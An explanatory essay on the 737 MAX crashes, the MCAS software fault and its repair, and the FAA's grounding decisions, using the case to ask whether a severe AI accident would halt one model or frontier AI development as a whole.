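# The Boeing 737 MAX grounding: why one aircraft was halted and not a technology, and whether AI disasters would go the same way

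## The crashes, the grounding and the question about AI

The Boeing 737 MAX is a twin-engine, single-aisle passenger jet, the newest generation of the 737, which Boeing has built since the 1960s. Two of them crashed, on 29 October 2018 and 10 March 2019, killing 346 people. Regulators around the world then grounded the model, forbidding airlines to fly it. The American ban ran from 13 March 2019 to 18 November 2020. Older 737s and other makers' airliners kept flying in the meantime, and manufacturers kept developing new ones.

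Some people who worry about AI think a bad accident, well short of a catastrophe for humanity, could lead governments to halt the rapid development of increasingly capable systems. The 737 MAX is about as clear a case as exists of governments stopping something after bad accidents, but they stopped only one model of aircraft.

### The crashes and the ban

Lion Air Flight 610 left Jakarta for Pangkal Pinang, Indonesia, at 6:20 a.m. and crashed into the Java Sea about 13 minutes later, killing all 189 people on board (Australian Transport Safety Bureau, *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*). Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 left Addis Ababa for Nairobi and crashed near the town of Bishoftu six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board (Ethiopia's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau, 2019). In both crashes, flight software called the Maneuvering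 Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) pushed the plane's nose down.

Three days after the second crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves and oversees civil aircraft in the United States, issued an emergency order grounding the 737 MAX. Dozens of other countries had already acted, according to Axios' *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (2019). The FAA's order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), covered only the two models in its title, which made up the MAX series at the time. It barred American airlines from flying them anywhere and anyone else from flying them in American territory. A jet already in the air could continue to its next planned landing but could not take off again.

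The FAA grounded the 737 MAX before it knew what had caused the two crashes. It cited new evidence from the Ethiopian wreckage and refined satellite tracking of the flight, which together raised the "possibility of a shared cause". That possibility was enough, because US law lets the head of the agency issue orders with immediate effect in a safety emergency. The FAA seldom grounds a whole aircraft type. Axios noted that it had last grounded a new one in 2013, after a series of battery fires on the Boeing 787 that killed nobody.

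The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020) gives the end of the story in two dates. The agency approved Boeing's redesign on 17 November 2020 and rescinded the grounding order the next day, 616 days after issuing it. (The figure of 619 days, which also circulates, is a miscount.)

The FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2020) rescinded the grounding order, but existing jets could not fly again that day. Newly certificated aircraft had to match the amended design from the start. For American jets that were already certificated, the order stayed in force for two more days, until the FAA published a permanent rule that required repairs before further flight. Airlines also had to retrain their pilots.

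The FAA's authority covers only American airlines and American airspace, so for foreign jets it relied on the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs international civil aviation. The agency would restrict a jet's access to US airspace if its home regulator did not require the new design or something at least as safe. The "worldwide" grounding consisted of many separate bans, each with its own start and end.

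### Why the law treats a model as one thing

After two crashes on two airlines, regulators grounded every jet of the same model, including hundreds that had never had any trouble. They did so because of how they approve aircraft.

US law does this in three steps, which the United States Code's *Type certificates, production certificates, airworthiness certificates, and design and production organization certificates* (2019) lays down:

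- A **type certificate** approves the design. The FAA issues it after finding that the aircraft is properly designed and manufactured, performs properly and meets the safety standards.
- A production certificate lets the manufacturer build what the statute calls a "duplicate" of the approved aircraft.
- An airworthiness certificate goes to the owner of each individual jet, once the FAA finds that the jet conforms to its type certificate and is in condition for safe operation.

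The FAA examines the design once. After that, each new jet only has to be shown to match it. This saves an enormous amount of work, but any mistake in the approved drawings or software ends up in every jet built to match them.

When a manufacturer changes an approved aircraft, US federal regulations (eCFR) require a new type certificate only if the change is "so extensive that a substantially complete investigation of compliance" is necessary. Otherwise, the variant gets an amended type certificate, and the FAA concentrates on what is different. The FAA certified the 737 MAX this way, as a variant of the older 737.

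Regulators deal with unsafe designs mainly through the **airworthiness directive**, a binding order that sets out what owners must do to a given product. Under the eCFR's *Airworthiness Directives*, they issue one when a product has an unsafe condition that is likely to exist or develop in other products of the same type design. A design flaw meets this test and leads to a rule for the whole fleet, whereas a part that a mechanic fitted badly to one jet does not, because other jets are unlikely to have the same problem.

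The same wording also limits how far a directive can go. The FAA cannot use a finding about one type design to issue a directive against another manufacturer's aircraft; it would need a separate finding. But directives also apply to engines, propellers and appliances, so one about a fault in a widely used engine could affect several aircraft models from different manufacturers.

A directive can require an inspection, limit how pilots operate an aircraft, or set a deadline for a repair, all without grounding the aircraft. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued one that changed the MAX's flight manual and left the jets in service, as the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) recounts. That later document is the directive that replaced the grounding order. It is far stricter and requires new software, rewired controls, a sensor test and a trial flight for each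 aircraft before it carries passengers again.

The emergency order of March 2019 was blunter than either directive. It prescribed no repair, because none was available. The FAA did not suspend or revoke the type certificate, although it has the power to do so. The order covered only two models, which the FAA said shared "nearly identical design features", and left out the older 737s.

### What a halt can stop

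A **product-level halt** stops one model or version of a product but not other products that use the same technology. A **technology-level halt** stops every product of a kind, or the development of new ones, whoever makes them. The MAX grounding was a product-level halt, whereas a ban on all passenger jets, or on designing new ones, would have been a technology-level halt.

That distinction concerns which products a halt covers. Halts also differ in what they forbid people to do with those products. There are four possibilities, and some carry over to AI better than others.

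| What the halt stops | For an airliner | For an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Flying it | Running it, whether for customers or inside the company that built it |
| Sale | Delivering it to airlines | Offering it to customers, or releasing it for download |
| Manufacture | Building more jets to the approved design | Making more copies, which mostly means copying files |
| Development of successors | Designing and testing the next version or the next aircraft | Training and testing the next model |

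The grounding order prohibited operating the aircraft but not building or selling it. The FAA could still permit flights without passengers for storage, repair and "production flight testing", a manufacturer's check flights of newly built jets. It could also issue experimental certificates so that Boeing could test design changes. Some of these exceptions were unavoidable, because Boeing could not have fixed the aircraft without flying it. Boeing kept building the jets for part of the ban, and the FAA set up a special procedure, with individual in-person inspections, for those "manufactured since the grounding".

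A ban on one activity can put economic pressure on other activities. An airline has little reason to accept and pay for a jet that it is not allowed to fly, and a factory cannot stockpile aircraft forever. But this pressure is different from an order to stop, and it affects only one company. It puts no pressure on a competitor, who may well gain from it.

Two of the rows need more care when applied to AI. Manufacture hardly matters as a separate step, because copying a model takes very little effort compared with creating it. Use splits into public use and **internal use**, since a developer can withdraw a model from the public and keep running it on its own computers, including for research on the next model. Internal use has no good parallel in aviation. Boeing could not have used grounded 737s to design a better aeroplane, except by learning from the test flights.

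### Why the scope matters for AI

The idea that a disaster might interrupt AI progress appears in serious work on the **intelligence explosion**, a process in which machines more intelligent than humans design still more intelligent machines, which do the same in turn, until the result is far beyond any human mind. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) set out the argument for it carefully in *The Singularity*. His premises are that there will be AI of at least human level; that if there is, AI more intelligent than any human will soon follow; and that if that happens, there will soon be AI that surpasses the most intelligent human by as much as that human surpasses a mouse. The last step requires each system to be able to create a successor significantly more intelligent than itself.

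Chalmers attached the condition "absent defeaters" to every step. He defined a defeater as anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from exercising their capacity to create intelligent systems. He named three kinds, "disasters, disinclination, and active prevention", and thought that nothing internal to AI could rule them out.

This does not support the view that an AI accident would stop AI. Chalmers's example of a disaster is a nuclear war that sets back humanity's technological capacity enormously. Such a war would destroy the means of developing AI without anyone having to decide to stop, and no developer would be spared for having a different model. An AI accident on the scale of the MAX crashes, or a hundred times worse, would probably leave the data centres, researchers and published methods intact. If it stopped anything, it would be because people reacted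 by losing the wish to go on or by forbidding others to. In Chalmers's terms, the accident would matter as a cause of disinclination or active prevention, and his example of active prevention is a decision to prevent the research itself.

The MAX is relevant here because a decision to halt one product can leave the rest of the technology untouched. Suppose that a severe accident leads a government to order one AI model off the market. This is plausible, since in June 2026 the US government ordered the suspension of two models made by the AI company Anthropic. The developer's rivals would carry on as before, and the developer might still be free to use the withdrawn model internally and to train the next one. The order would not have prevented any of the steps in Chalmers's chain.

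To break one, the halt would have to reach the fourth row of the table for every developer capable of taking the next step. For AI, that means halting **frontier development**, the training and testing of new models at or near the highest level of general capability (**frontier models**). A halt on a single model that also covered internal use would fall in between. It could slow a developer that relied on the model for its research, but the effect on the field would depend on what models other developers have.

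The length of a halt matters as well as its scope. Chalmers took "soon" to mean within decades, and on that scale even a halt to the whole technology would make little difference if it lasted twenty months, as the MAX grounding did. He also thought "within years" would be a reasonable guess for the later steps, and reported that some people would say days. The faster one expects the explosion to go, the more difference a twenty-month pause could make, provided that people used it to make the systems safer, since a pause alone would only delay the explosion.

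The hope that a disaster would interrupt AI progress therefore depends on governments halting a much wider range of products than the FAA did in 2019, which they might do. The FAA's test is whether the same unsafe condition is likely in other products of the same type design, and drawings and specifications define an aircraft's type design. Different companies may develop their AI models in much the same way, and if one model did something terrible, it would be much harder to say with confidence that other models didn't share the fault.

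## The fault in the flight software and its repair

Engineers worked out exactly what had gone wrong with the 737 MAX and could show that older 737s did not have the software responsible, called MCAS. MCAS acted on readings from a single sensor. When the reading was falsely high, MCAS pushed the nose down, then pushed it down again after the pilots corrected it.

### Why Boeing added MCAS

The MAX has larger and more powerful engines than the previous generation, the 737 NG ("Next Generation"). Boeing mounted them higher and further forward because of their size. This changed how the aircraft handles at a high **angle of attack**, the angle at which the wings meet the oncoming air. If the angle grows too large, the wings stall, meaning they lose much of their lift.

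US rules require that a pilot has to pull harder on the control column as the angle of attack rises towards a stall. In a summary of its review of the redesign, the FAA (2020) explained that without MCAS the MAX's column would have felt lighter than the rules allow in a few situations, such as an approach to a stall or a very tight turn. Airliners do not normally fly like this, but the manufacturer has to show that they would handle properly if they did. Boeing chose to meet the requirement with software. MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to lower the nose, so the pilot had to pull harder to hold it up.

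Boeing also had a commercial reason for wanting the MAX to feel like the NG. If the two were similar enough, airlines could move their pilots to the MAX without paying for simulator training, which would make the aircraft easier to sell.

Pilots did not learn about MCAS from their manuals either, according to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the final report on the Lion Air crash by Indonesia's transport safety committee. From March 2016, Boeing proposed leaving MCAS out of the operating manual and the official list of differences between the two generations of 737, and the FAA agreed. Boeing argued that MCAS ran automatically in the background, that crews would not normally encounter it, and that an existing emergency procedure would deal with a malfunction. KNKT found that these discussions had not considered the kind of failure that later occurred.

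### How a false reading became a dive

Pilots raise and lower the nose with two sets of surfaces at the tail. Pulling or pushing the column moves the elevators, which are hinged to the back of the stabiliser. Switches on the control wheel run an electric motor that tilts the stabiliser. Pilots use this second control, called trim, so that they don't have to keep pulling or pushing the column to fly level. If the stabiliser tilts far enough the wrong way, the elevators can't make up for it.

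In the original design, the failure went like this:

1. One of the two angle-of-attack sensors, which are small vanes on either side of the forward fuselage, gives a reading that is far too high. The aircraft has two flight control computers, but only one of them runs MCAS on any given flight, and it uses only the sensor on its own side.
2. The pilots retract the flaps after take-off and fly by hand. MCAS works only in this condition, so it now activates. It tilts the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees per second, up to a limit of 2.5 degrees at low speed, which takes a little over nine seconds.
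3. The pilot pulls back on the column. On a 737, this normally interrupts any trim command in the opposite direction. Boeing had disabled that safeguard while MCAS was active, because MCAS had to work while a pilot was pulling.
4. The pilot presses the trim switch to bring the nose back up. This stops MCAS, but it also resets it.
5. Five seconds after the pilot releases the switch, MCAS activates again if the sensor still reads high. It starts from wherever the stabiliser happens to be.

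The pilot's own correction therefore allowed MCAS to push the nose down again. Boeing had assumed that pilots would hold the trim switch until they had completely undone the movement, so that each cycle would end where it began. If a pilot pressed the switch only briefly, each cycle left the aircraft trimmed further nose-down. KNKT identified three ways to prevent this. The crew could trim fully after each activation, stop using the trim switch altogether, or use the cutout switches, which disconnect the motor. A crew that had never heard of MCAS had no particular reason to think of leaving the trim switch alone, and would have had to recognise the problem to choose the cutout switches.

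A change late in development made all this much more dangerous. Boeing originally limited MCAS to 0.6 degrees of stabiliser movement per activation. In March 2016 it raised the limit to 2.5 degrees at low speed, because flight tests had shown that the aircraft needed a larger correction near a stall. (At high speed, where the stabiliser has more effect, the limit was 0.65 degrees.) The stabiliser can move at most 4.2 degrees nose-down from neutral. Reaching that point would have taken seven uncorrected activations under the original limit, but took only two under the new one.

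Boeing tested unwanted MCAS activations in a flight simulator in 2012 and reassessed them after the change. It rated them "major" in normal flight, a milder category than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". But its engineers had simulated only the movement of the stabiliser, not a faulty sensor, which would have set off several alarms at once. They also had not adequately assessed the effects of repeated activations.

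The rating mattered because it made relying on a single sensor acceptable. The rules allow a "major" failure about once in 100,000 flight hours, but a "hazardous" one no more than once in 10 million, which generally requires readings from two sensors. KNKT estimated the actual failure rate on the MAX at about one in a million, which falls between the two limits. The estimate is very rough because it rests on a single failure in about 500,000 hours of flying with two sensors per aircraft. On that estimate, the design met the rules only if one accepted Boeing's view of how well pilots would cope.

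### What happened on the Lion Air jet

In November 2017, Xtra Aerospace, a repair shop in Florida, worked on the sensor that later failed on Lion Air Flight 610 and most likely calibrated it wrongly. The company used a different measuring instrument from the one in the sensor maker's manual and had no written instructions for it. Tests later showed that one switch in the wrong position could have caused the calibration error and hidden it from the final check. The FAA's local office had accepted the instrument without noticing that the instructions were missing.

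Mechanics fitted the sensor to the jet in Denpasar, Bali, the day before the crash. On the next flight it read 21 degrees higher than the sensor on the other side. A test after installation should have caught this, but investigators could not establish that anyone had done it properly. The FAA revoked Xtra's repair certificate on the day the Indonesian report came out, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019).

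The first crew to fly with the faulty sensor survived. On the flight from Denpasar to Jakarta, MCAS activated 12 times before they used the cutout switches, 3 minutes and 40 seconds into the problem. They flew on to Jakarta, moving the stabiliser with a hand-operated wheel. The FAA later concluded from this flight that an average crew with no warning could sort out the failure using existing procedures. I think the flight is weaker evidence than the FAA took it to be, because although the crew solved the problem, Boeing's analysis had assumed that pilots would respond within three seconds.

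The next morning's crew did not find it. The captain pulled back on the column less than two seconds after MCAS first activated, and for some time kept control by trimming against it. He then handed over to the first officer, whose trim inputs were too small. By the end, the flight recorder showed a pull of 103 pounds (47 kilograms) on the column, and the aircraft was still descending. Regulations allow a pull of up to 75 pounds for short periods.

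KNKT thought conditions in the cockpit had made the problem very hard to recognise. The false reading set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and kept it on from lift-off. It also corrupted the airspeed and altitude displays, which produced further warnings. The emergency procedure that would have helped was for a "runaway" stabiliser, one that moves continuously, but MCAS kept stopping and starting. The noise of the stick shaker may also have drowned out the sound of the trim wheel, which spins when the stabiliser moves.

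Boeing had intended every MAX to warn its pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but the software showed the warning only if the airline had bought an optional display. About 20% of airlines had, but Lion Air was not among them, so its pilots lacked a warning that could have helped. Boeing discovered the software error in 2017, decided that it did not affect safety, and scheduled the fix for 2020.

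KNKT listed nine contributing factors. According to the summary of the findings in *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019), Boeing had set off the chain of events, but the crash would not have happened without the other factors. A correctly calibrated sensor would have prevented it, and a better response from the crew might have. But aircraft designers have to expect bad repairs and confused crews, and KNKT concluded that MCAS "was not a fail-safe design".

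### What happened on the Ethiopian jet

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions for dealing with this failure to the flight manual. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 disconnected the motor, the central step in those instructions, but still crashed. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) gives a second-by-second account of how this happened.

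Shortly after lift-off, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, while the right one showed about 15. The captain engaged the autopilot on the third attempt, but it disconnected after 32 seconds. Once the flaps were up, MCAS ran for nine seconds and moved the stabiliser from 4.6 to 2.1 on a scale where 4 is neutral and 0 is fully nose-down. The captain trimmed for about two seconds, which brought it back to 2.3. Five seconds later MCAS activated again, and he trimmed for nine seconds, but this only returned the stabiliser to 2.3.

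The first officer then suggested using the cutout switches, and the captain agreed. When MCAS next triggered, the stabiliser did not move. The crew had stopped MCAS about 40 seconds after it first activated, far sooner than the Lion Air crew that survived.

But the crew had disconnected the motor while the stabiliser was still tilted well towards nose-down, and could now move it only with the hand wheel. For the next two and a half minutes they struggled to hold the nose up, pulling on the column with 80 to 110 pounds of force. The engines' reference setting stayed near its take-off value for most of the flight, and the jet exceeded its maximum operating speed of 340 knots. The crew then used the electric trim again, which required the motor to be back on. About five seconds after their last input, MCAS moved the stabiliser from 2.3 units to 1. The recorders stopped 23 seconds after that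 activation began, with the nose more than 40 degrees below the horizon.

The Ethiopian investigators named MCAS as the probable cause. They cited "repetitive and uncommanded" nose-down inputs, caused by a false sensor reading, and an "unrecoverable activation system", according to the text reproduced by the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, a crash database. Werfelman (2023) reported the same finding for the Flight Safety Foundation in *Uncommanded Inputs*.

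Investigators from the US National Transportation Safety Board and its French counterpart, the BEA, agreed that MCAS had played a central part, but disputed two other points. The first was why the sensor failed. The Ethiopian investigators blamed an electrical fault in the aircraft, while the other two agencies said all the evidence pointed to a bird hitting the vane, according to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error*. A bird strike fits better with how the electronics work. The FAA explained that the aircraft detects a broken circuit in the sensor and marks the data as invalid, but cannot detect a bent or broken vane this way. That is a general description, though, not evidence about this particular sensor.

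The second dispute was about the crew. Jeff Guzzetti, a former investigator for both US agencies, accepted that Boeing was responsible but told AviationPros that the Ethiopian report was "deeply flawed" and played down failings by the crew and the airline. Javier de Luis, an aerospace professor at MIT whose sister died on the flight, feared that such criticism would make people doubt the main cause of both crashes.

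The crew's short trim inputs and high speed seem to have made a bad situation worse. But neither dispute affects the case for changing the software. Because of one false sensor reading, the pilots had a few minutes to solve a problem that should never have arisen on an airliner, and the FAA afterwards required that safety not depend on how quickly a crew carried out an emergency procedure.

### Seven problems and seven corrections

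Soon after the first crash, the FAA told Boeing to address the flight control software. The early work dealt mainly with the conditions under which MCAS activated and reset. After the second crash, the review widened to the rest of the Speed Trim System, which includes MCAS, and the FAA eventually required Boeing to correct seven issues.

| Safety issue | Correction |
|---|---|
| A false reading from one angle-of-attack sensor could activate MCAS | The software uses both sensors and guards against activation when one is wrong |
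| MCAS reset whenever the pilot used the trim switch, and could then repeat | MCAS can activate only once each time the angle of attack becomes high |
| Repeated activations could tilt the stabiliser too far for the elevators to counter | MCAS stops while the pilots can still control the nose with the column alone |
| Both crews were unable to manage the stabiliser and the many warnings | Boeing added or revised eight emergency procedures and proposed more training, on top of the software changes |
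| The warning that the sensors disagreed worked only with an optional display | The warning works on every MAX |
| A very unlikely computer fault could also move the stabiliser and require a quick response | The two flight control computers check trim commands and shut down erroneous ones |
| A miscalibrated sensor had passed through repair and installation undetected | The repair manual includes a further independent check, and airlines must test both sensors on every jet before it returns to service |

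The most important change is that the software now compares the two sensors. If their readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, it switches off the whole Speed Trim System, including MCAS, for the rest of the flight and alerts the crew. Boeing chose 5.5 degrees to allow for the sensors' normal tolerances and for brief differences in airflow on the two sides of the fuselage. The readings differed by 21 degrees on the Lion Air jet and by as much as 59 on the Ethiopian jet, so the new software would have caught both faults, whether the cause was a bird, a wiring fault or a careless repair.

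MCAS is now limited to one activation, which can happen only if the angle of attack goes from low to high after the flaps are up and the pilot is flying by hand. In both crashes the faulty sensor was already reading high before the crew retracted the flaps, so this condition alone should have prevented the first push. If a pilot uses the trim switch during a genuine activation, MCAS pauses and can then use only what is left of its original allowance, instead of starting afresh as it did before. Once the angle of attack falls, MCAS returns the stabiliser to where it was, or to the new position the pilot has chosen.

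The limit on the stabiliser's position protects the aircraft even if MCAS activates wrongly. The old software moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount regardless of its position, so repeated movements could add up. The new software stops the stabiliser at a point where the elevators still have enough effect for the pilot to control the aircraft without trimming.

The cross-check between the computers deals with a failure inside a single integrated circuit that could have sent the stabiliser a wrong command. This fault had not caused either crash, but Boeing and the FAA found it while analysing the whole system. They also found wires in the trim system that ran closer together than the rules allow, and Boeing had to separate or reroute them. The repair therefore covered more than the faults the accident investigators had identified, which is partly why it took so long.

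Some people thought MCAS should be removed. The FAA received about 230 submissions on its proposed repair order, and several, including one from families of people who died on Flight 302, objected to the basic design or to MCAS being unavailable after a sensor failure. The FAA replied that the MAX needs MCAS to meet the handling rules when everything is working, but can fly and land safely without it. It compared this to a twin-engine aircraft, which must be able to continue on one engine but may not start a flight with only one working. The argument is sound, but it also means that MCAS, which Boeing had given enough power to crash the aircraft, was never essential to keeping it in the air. Boeing had added the system to improve the feel of the controls in situations that passengers would almost never experience.

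### Training and testing

The repair undid one of the main commercial advantages of the original design. Before flying the modified MAX, every US airline pilot had to complete special training, including sessions in a full flight simulator. The FAA also added topics to the training that pilots repeat regularly. It set these requirements with regulators from Canada, Brazil and the European Union, after airline pilots with different levels of experience had tried the new procedures. Including airline pilots addressed a weakness KNKT had pointed out in relying on test pilots, who usually know more about an aircraft's design, and fly better, than the people who will operate it.

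The FAA said it spent more than 60,000 hours on the review, with over 40 engineers, inspectors, pilots and support staff working full time. It ran about 50 hours of flight and simulator tests itself and analysed more than 4,000 hours of tests by Boeing, so the manufacturer still did most of the testing. As a check, the FAA appointed a board of experts who had not worked on the original certification, some of them from NASA and the US Air Force. Boeing and the FAA had to resolve every finding that the board considered necessary for the aircraft's return.

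This effort was worthwhile because engineers could reproduce the failure. They could feed a false angle of attack into a simulator, watch what the old software did, install the new software and try again. They could do the same for a failed circuit, then confirm the results in flight. If the regulator had known only that the MAX sometimes dived, and not why, it could not have tested a repair this way. It would have had to keep the fleet grounded or accept that the problem might return.

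### What the older 737s shared

Knowing the cause also helped regulators decide which aircraft were affected. The NG has a Speed Trim System but not MCAS, the function that had brought down both aircraft, so the FAA left the NG out of the certification work on the new software. It could do this without arguing that the NG was generally safer.

This boundary is arguably too neat, because several weaknesses behind the crashes were older than the MAX. They come close to being a **shared fault**, one that several products have because their makers used the same methods or parts. KNKT reported that the stick shaker had gone off during or shortly after take-off 25 times on 737s over 17 years, or about once in 10 million flight hours, mostly because of faulty angle-of-attack readings. KNKT cited these events to show that Boeing should have foreseen the sensor failure, but they also show that the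 failure was not unique to the MAX. An NG crew with a bad sensor could face much the same confusing warnings.

Pilots of an earlier 737 would not face software that responded to a bad sensor by repeatedly lowering the nose. A sensor failure that was a nuisance on that aircraft was deadly on the MAX, and this difference justified grounding only the MAX.

The hand wheel is a harder case because older 737s have it too, and their pilots also rely on it after disconnecting the stabiliser motor, whatever made the stabiliser move. The FAA knew of concerns that the wheel had been too hard to turn during the accidents, and made Boeing analyse and measure the force required. Boeing showed that the force met the rules up to the maximum operating speed. But the Ethiopian jet exceeded that speed less than a minute after its crew disconnected the motor, so the tests do not fully settle whether its pilots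 could have turned the wheel. The FAA did not treat this as a reason to ground the NG, but said Boeing would review whether some of the MAX's other changes could improve the older aircraft.

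## How regulators decided to ground the aircraft and to let it fly again

The FAA let the 737 MAX keep flying for four and a half months after the Lion Air crash. It knew within days that one bad sensor could make MCAS push the nose down repeatedly, but it expected pilots to cope until Boeing had new software. After a second aircraft crashed, dozens of other regulators grounded the MAX before the FAA did.

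### Why the first crash brought only a new procedure

Indonesian investigators gave the FAA a preliminary analysis of the flight recorder on 4 November 2018, six days after the crash. They had found a faulty angle-of-attack reading and strange stabiliser movements, which the FAA and Boeing traced to repeated MCAS activations. The next day the FAA quickly assessed the risk and concluded that it had to act urgently. It issued an emergency airworthiness directive on 7 November.

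The directive changed the flight manual but not the aircraft. If the stabiliser moved without a command and the crew noticed at least one of nine other signs, such as a vibrating control column or disagreeing airspeed displays, they had to follow the procedure for a runaway stabiliser. The FAA planned to require a permanent fix later. It thought the procedure would be enough until then because it had worked for the crew who flew the jet the day before it crashed.

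The directive still did not mention MCAS. FAA engineers had named the system in a draft, but the agency removed the name, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Stephen Dickson, who later became head of the FAA, explained that the name did not appear in pilots' manuals and might have confused them in an emergency. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, thought the omission kept pilots from properly understanding what the aircraft was doing. Endsley also objected that the FAA had required no training and that its long list of signs did not point clearly to an MCAS failure. Boeing described MCAS to airlines on 10 November, after many had asked, and most MAX pilots first learned of it then.

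The objection about training looks stronger in hindsight than the one about the name. The Ethiopian crew disconnected the stabiliser motor, as the directive required, but the FAA had not required pilots to practise the steps that follow.

Boeing and the FAA both treated pilots as the backup for MCAS. On 27 November, Boeing officials told the American Airlines pilots' union that the trained pilot was part of the system, and that new software would take "maybe six weeks-ish". Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, later told congressional staff that MCAS's reliance on a single sensor had not raised serious concerns, because the cockpit was designed for pilots to step in.

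Boeing had reason to doubt that pilots would respond fast enough. In late 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator, and judged the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes a response time of about four seconds. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about this test.

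### The risk estimate of December 2018

When the FAA learns of a fault in aircraft in service, its engineers can estimate how many crashes and deaths would follow if nobody fixed it. If the risk exceeds the agency's guidelines, they calculate how soon a fix is needed. The FAA therefore usually sets a deadline for the fix and lets the aircraft fly in the meantime.

FAA staff applied the method to MCAS on 3 December 2018 and presented the result to a review board in Seattle eight days later. They assumed that the fleet would grow to 4,800 aircraft and fly for 30 years, and that 1 crew in 100 would fail to respond properly when MCAS activated wrongly. They also assumed that each crash would kill everyone on board, plus five people on the ground for every 100 in the aircraft. They estimated that, with the November directive in force and the software unchanged, there would be about 15 fatal crashes,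 or roughly one every two years, and more than 2,900 deaths.

The estimate of 15 crashes was for a fleet of 4,800 jets, more than ten times as many as were then flying, left unrepaired for 30 years. The FAA expected a fix by July 2019. Spread evenly, 15 crashes would mean one for every 9,600 years of service by a single jet. The few hundred jets then flying would add up to only about 230 such years by July. On this rough arithmetic, the chance of an MCAS crash before the expected fix was a little over 2%.

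The expected number of crashes depended almost entirely on the assumption that 1 in 100 crews would fail to respond properly. If half had failed, the expected number before July would have been fifty times higher, or slightly more than one. Two crews were known to have faced the failure by December, and one of them had crashed. Neither had seen the directive, so pilots who had been warned would presumably fail less than half the time, but nobody had good grounds for putting the rate at 1%. The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that the FAA had no measurements of this kind, including of how pilots react to unusual events, AVweb reported.

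It is also unclear how far up the FAA the estimate went. Bahrami knew of the method but not the details of this analysis, and the agency would not tell the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure which senior officials had known. When the committee's chair asked whether the FAA should have grounded the aircraft in December, Dickson replied that the agency had not known the root cause of the crash. He later acknowledged in written answers that it had known a faulty sensor had triggered MCAS. The committee's report, written by its Democratic staff, is harsh on the FAA throughout, but on this point it relies on the agency's own answers. The full investigation took another ten months, but the FAA could tell what was wrong with the software without it.

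Boeing delivered nearly 150 more MAX jets between the two crashes. In February 2019, Bahrami and other FAA officials told two senior members of Congress that the Lion Air crash was a "one-off". The same month, FAA staff drafted a review of how they had approved MCAS and found no breach of the rules by Boeing.

### Four days in March 2019

Flight 302 crashed on a Sunday morning, and most of the decisions to ground the MAX came over the next three days. Times below are in UTC, four hours ahead of Washington for most of this period.

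| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 10 March, 05:44 | Flight 302 crashes. Ethiopian Airlines grounds its four remaining MAX jets from that day |
| 11 March, 10:00 | Deadline set by China for its airlines to stop flying the MAX. Indonesia acts about nine hours after China |
| 11 March | The FAA notifies other regulators that the aircraft may continue to fly |
| 12 March | Singapore, Australia, Britain, India and many others ban the aircraft |
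| 12 March, 19:00 | The European Union's ban takes effect |
| 12 March, 22:10 | The acting head of the FAA, Dan Elwell, announces that the agency sees "no basis to order grounding the aircraft" |
| 13 March, morning in Washington | Boeing shows the FAA evidence that links the two crashes |
| 13 March, 19:00 | The FAA announces the grounding, a few hours after Canada |

By one count, 51 other regulators had grounded the 737 MAX before the FAA did. This was unusual, because regulators tend to follow the authority that approved the design, which knows the most about it.

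China and the EU had less information than the FAA. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) treated that as a reason for caution. It cited similarities with the Lion Air crash, its own lack of direct access to the investigation, and how unusual it was for such a new aircraft to have two fatal accidents in less than six months. The FAA treated a lack of data as a reason not to act. In its notice of 11 March, it acknowledged the comparisons with Lion Air but wrote that it had "not been provided data to draw any conclusions or take any actions".

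Airliners continually broadcast their position, altitude and speed. On the day of the crash, the FAA had only a partial record of these broadcasts, from receivers on the ground. A fuller record from satellites arrived quickly, on 11 March, and analysts worked on it until the early hours of 13 March.

That morning Boeing asked for an urgent call. Bahrami told staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that Boeing had laid the tracks of the two flights over each other to show how similar they were. Boeing also reported that a part that moves the flaps had been found in the wreckage in the retracted position. MCAS works only when the flaps are up, so it could have been active on Flight 302. Bahrami then went to Elwell's office and told him they needed to ground the fleet. President Trump announced the decision shortly before the FAA did.

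The FAA grounded the aircraft before it had seen data from the Ethiopian flight recorders. It changed its mind because the two flights had followed similar paths and because of one piece of metal. The evidence about the metal came from Boeing, which had a commercial interest in a different finding. All this was still well short of proving that MCAS had caused the second crash. The FAA wanted a specific link between the crashes before it would act, whereas EASA acted because it could not rule one out.

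### Whether the FAA was right to wait

Greg Wallace of CNN reported that the inspector general found some engineers in the FAA's Seattle office had recommended grounding the MAX earlier, during the investigation, because of similarities between the two crashes. Officials there and at headquarters decided to wait for better data. Some evidence at the time also suggested that the crashes did not involve the same system.

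One engineer drafted a new risk analysis in those days that put the risk of deaths at 13 times the relevant FAA standard, according to Airlinerwatch (2023), an aviation news site that quoted the inspector general. The engineer never finished it because detailed flight data was lacking, and managers did not review it. An unfinished draft deserves less weight than a finished estimate. But the FAA was demanding data before it would ground the aircraft, and the same shortage of data kept this warning from reaching the people who made the decision.

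The FAA's steps after the accidents were in line with its usual process, HSToday reported, and the inspector general did not accuse the agency of breaking its own rules. The process itself therefore looks like the problem, because it gave officials no clear way to act on a suspicion they couldn't yet support with measurements.

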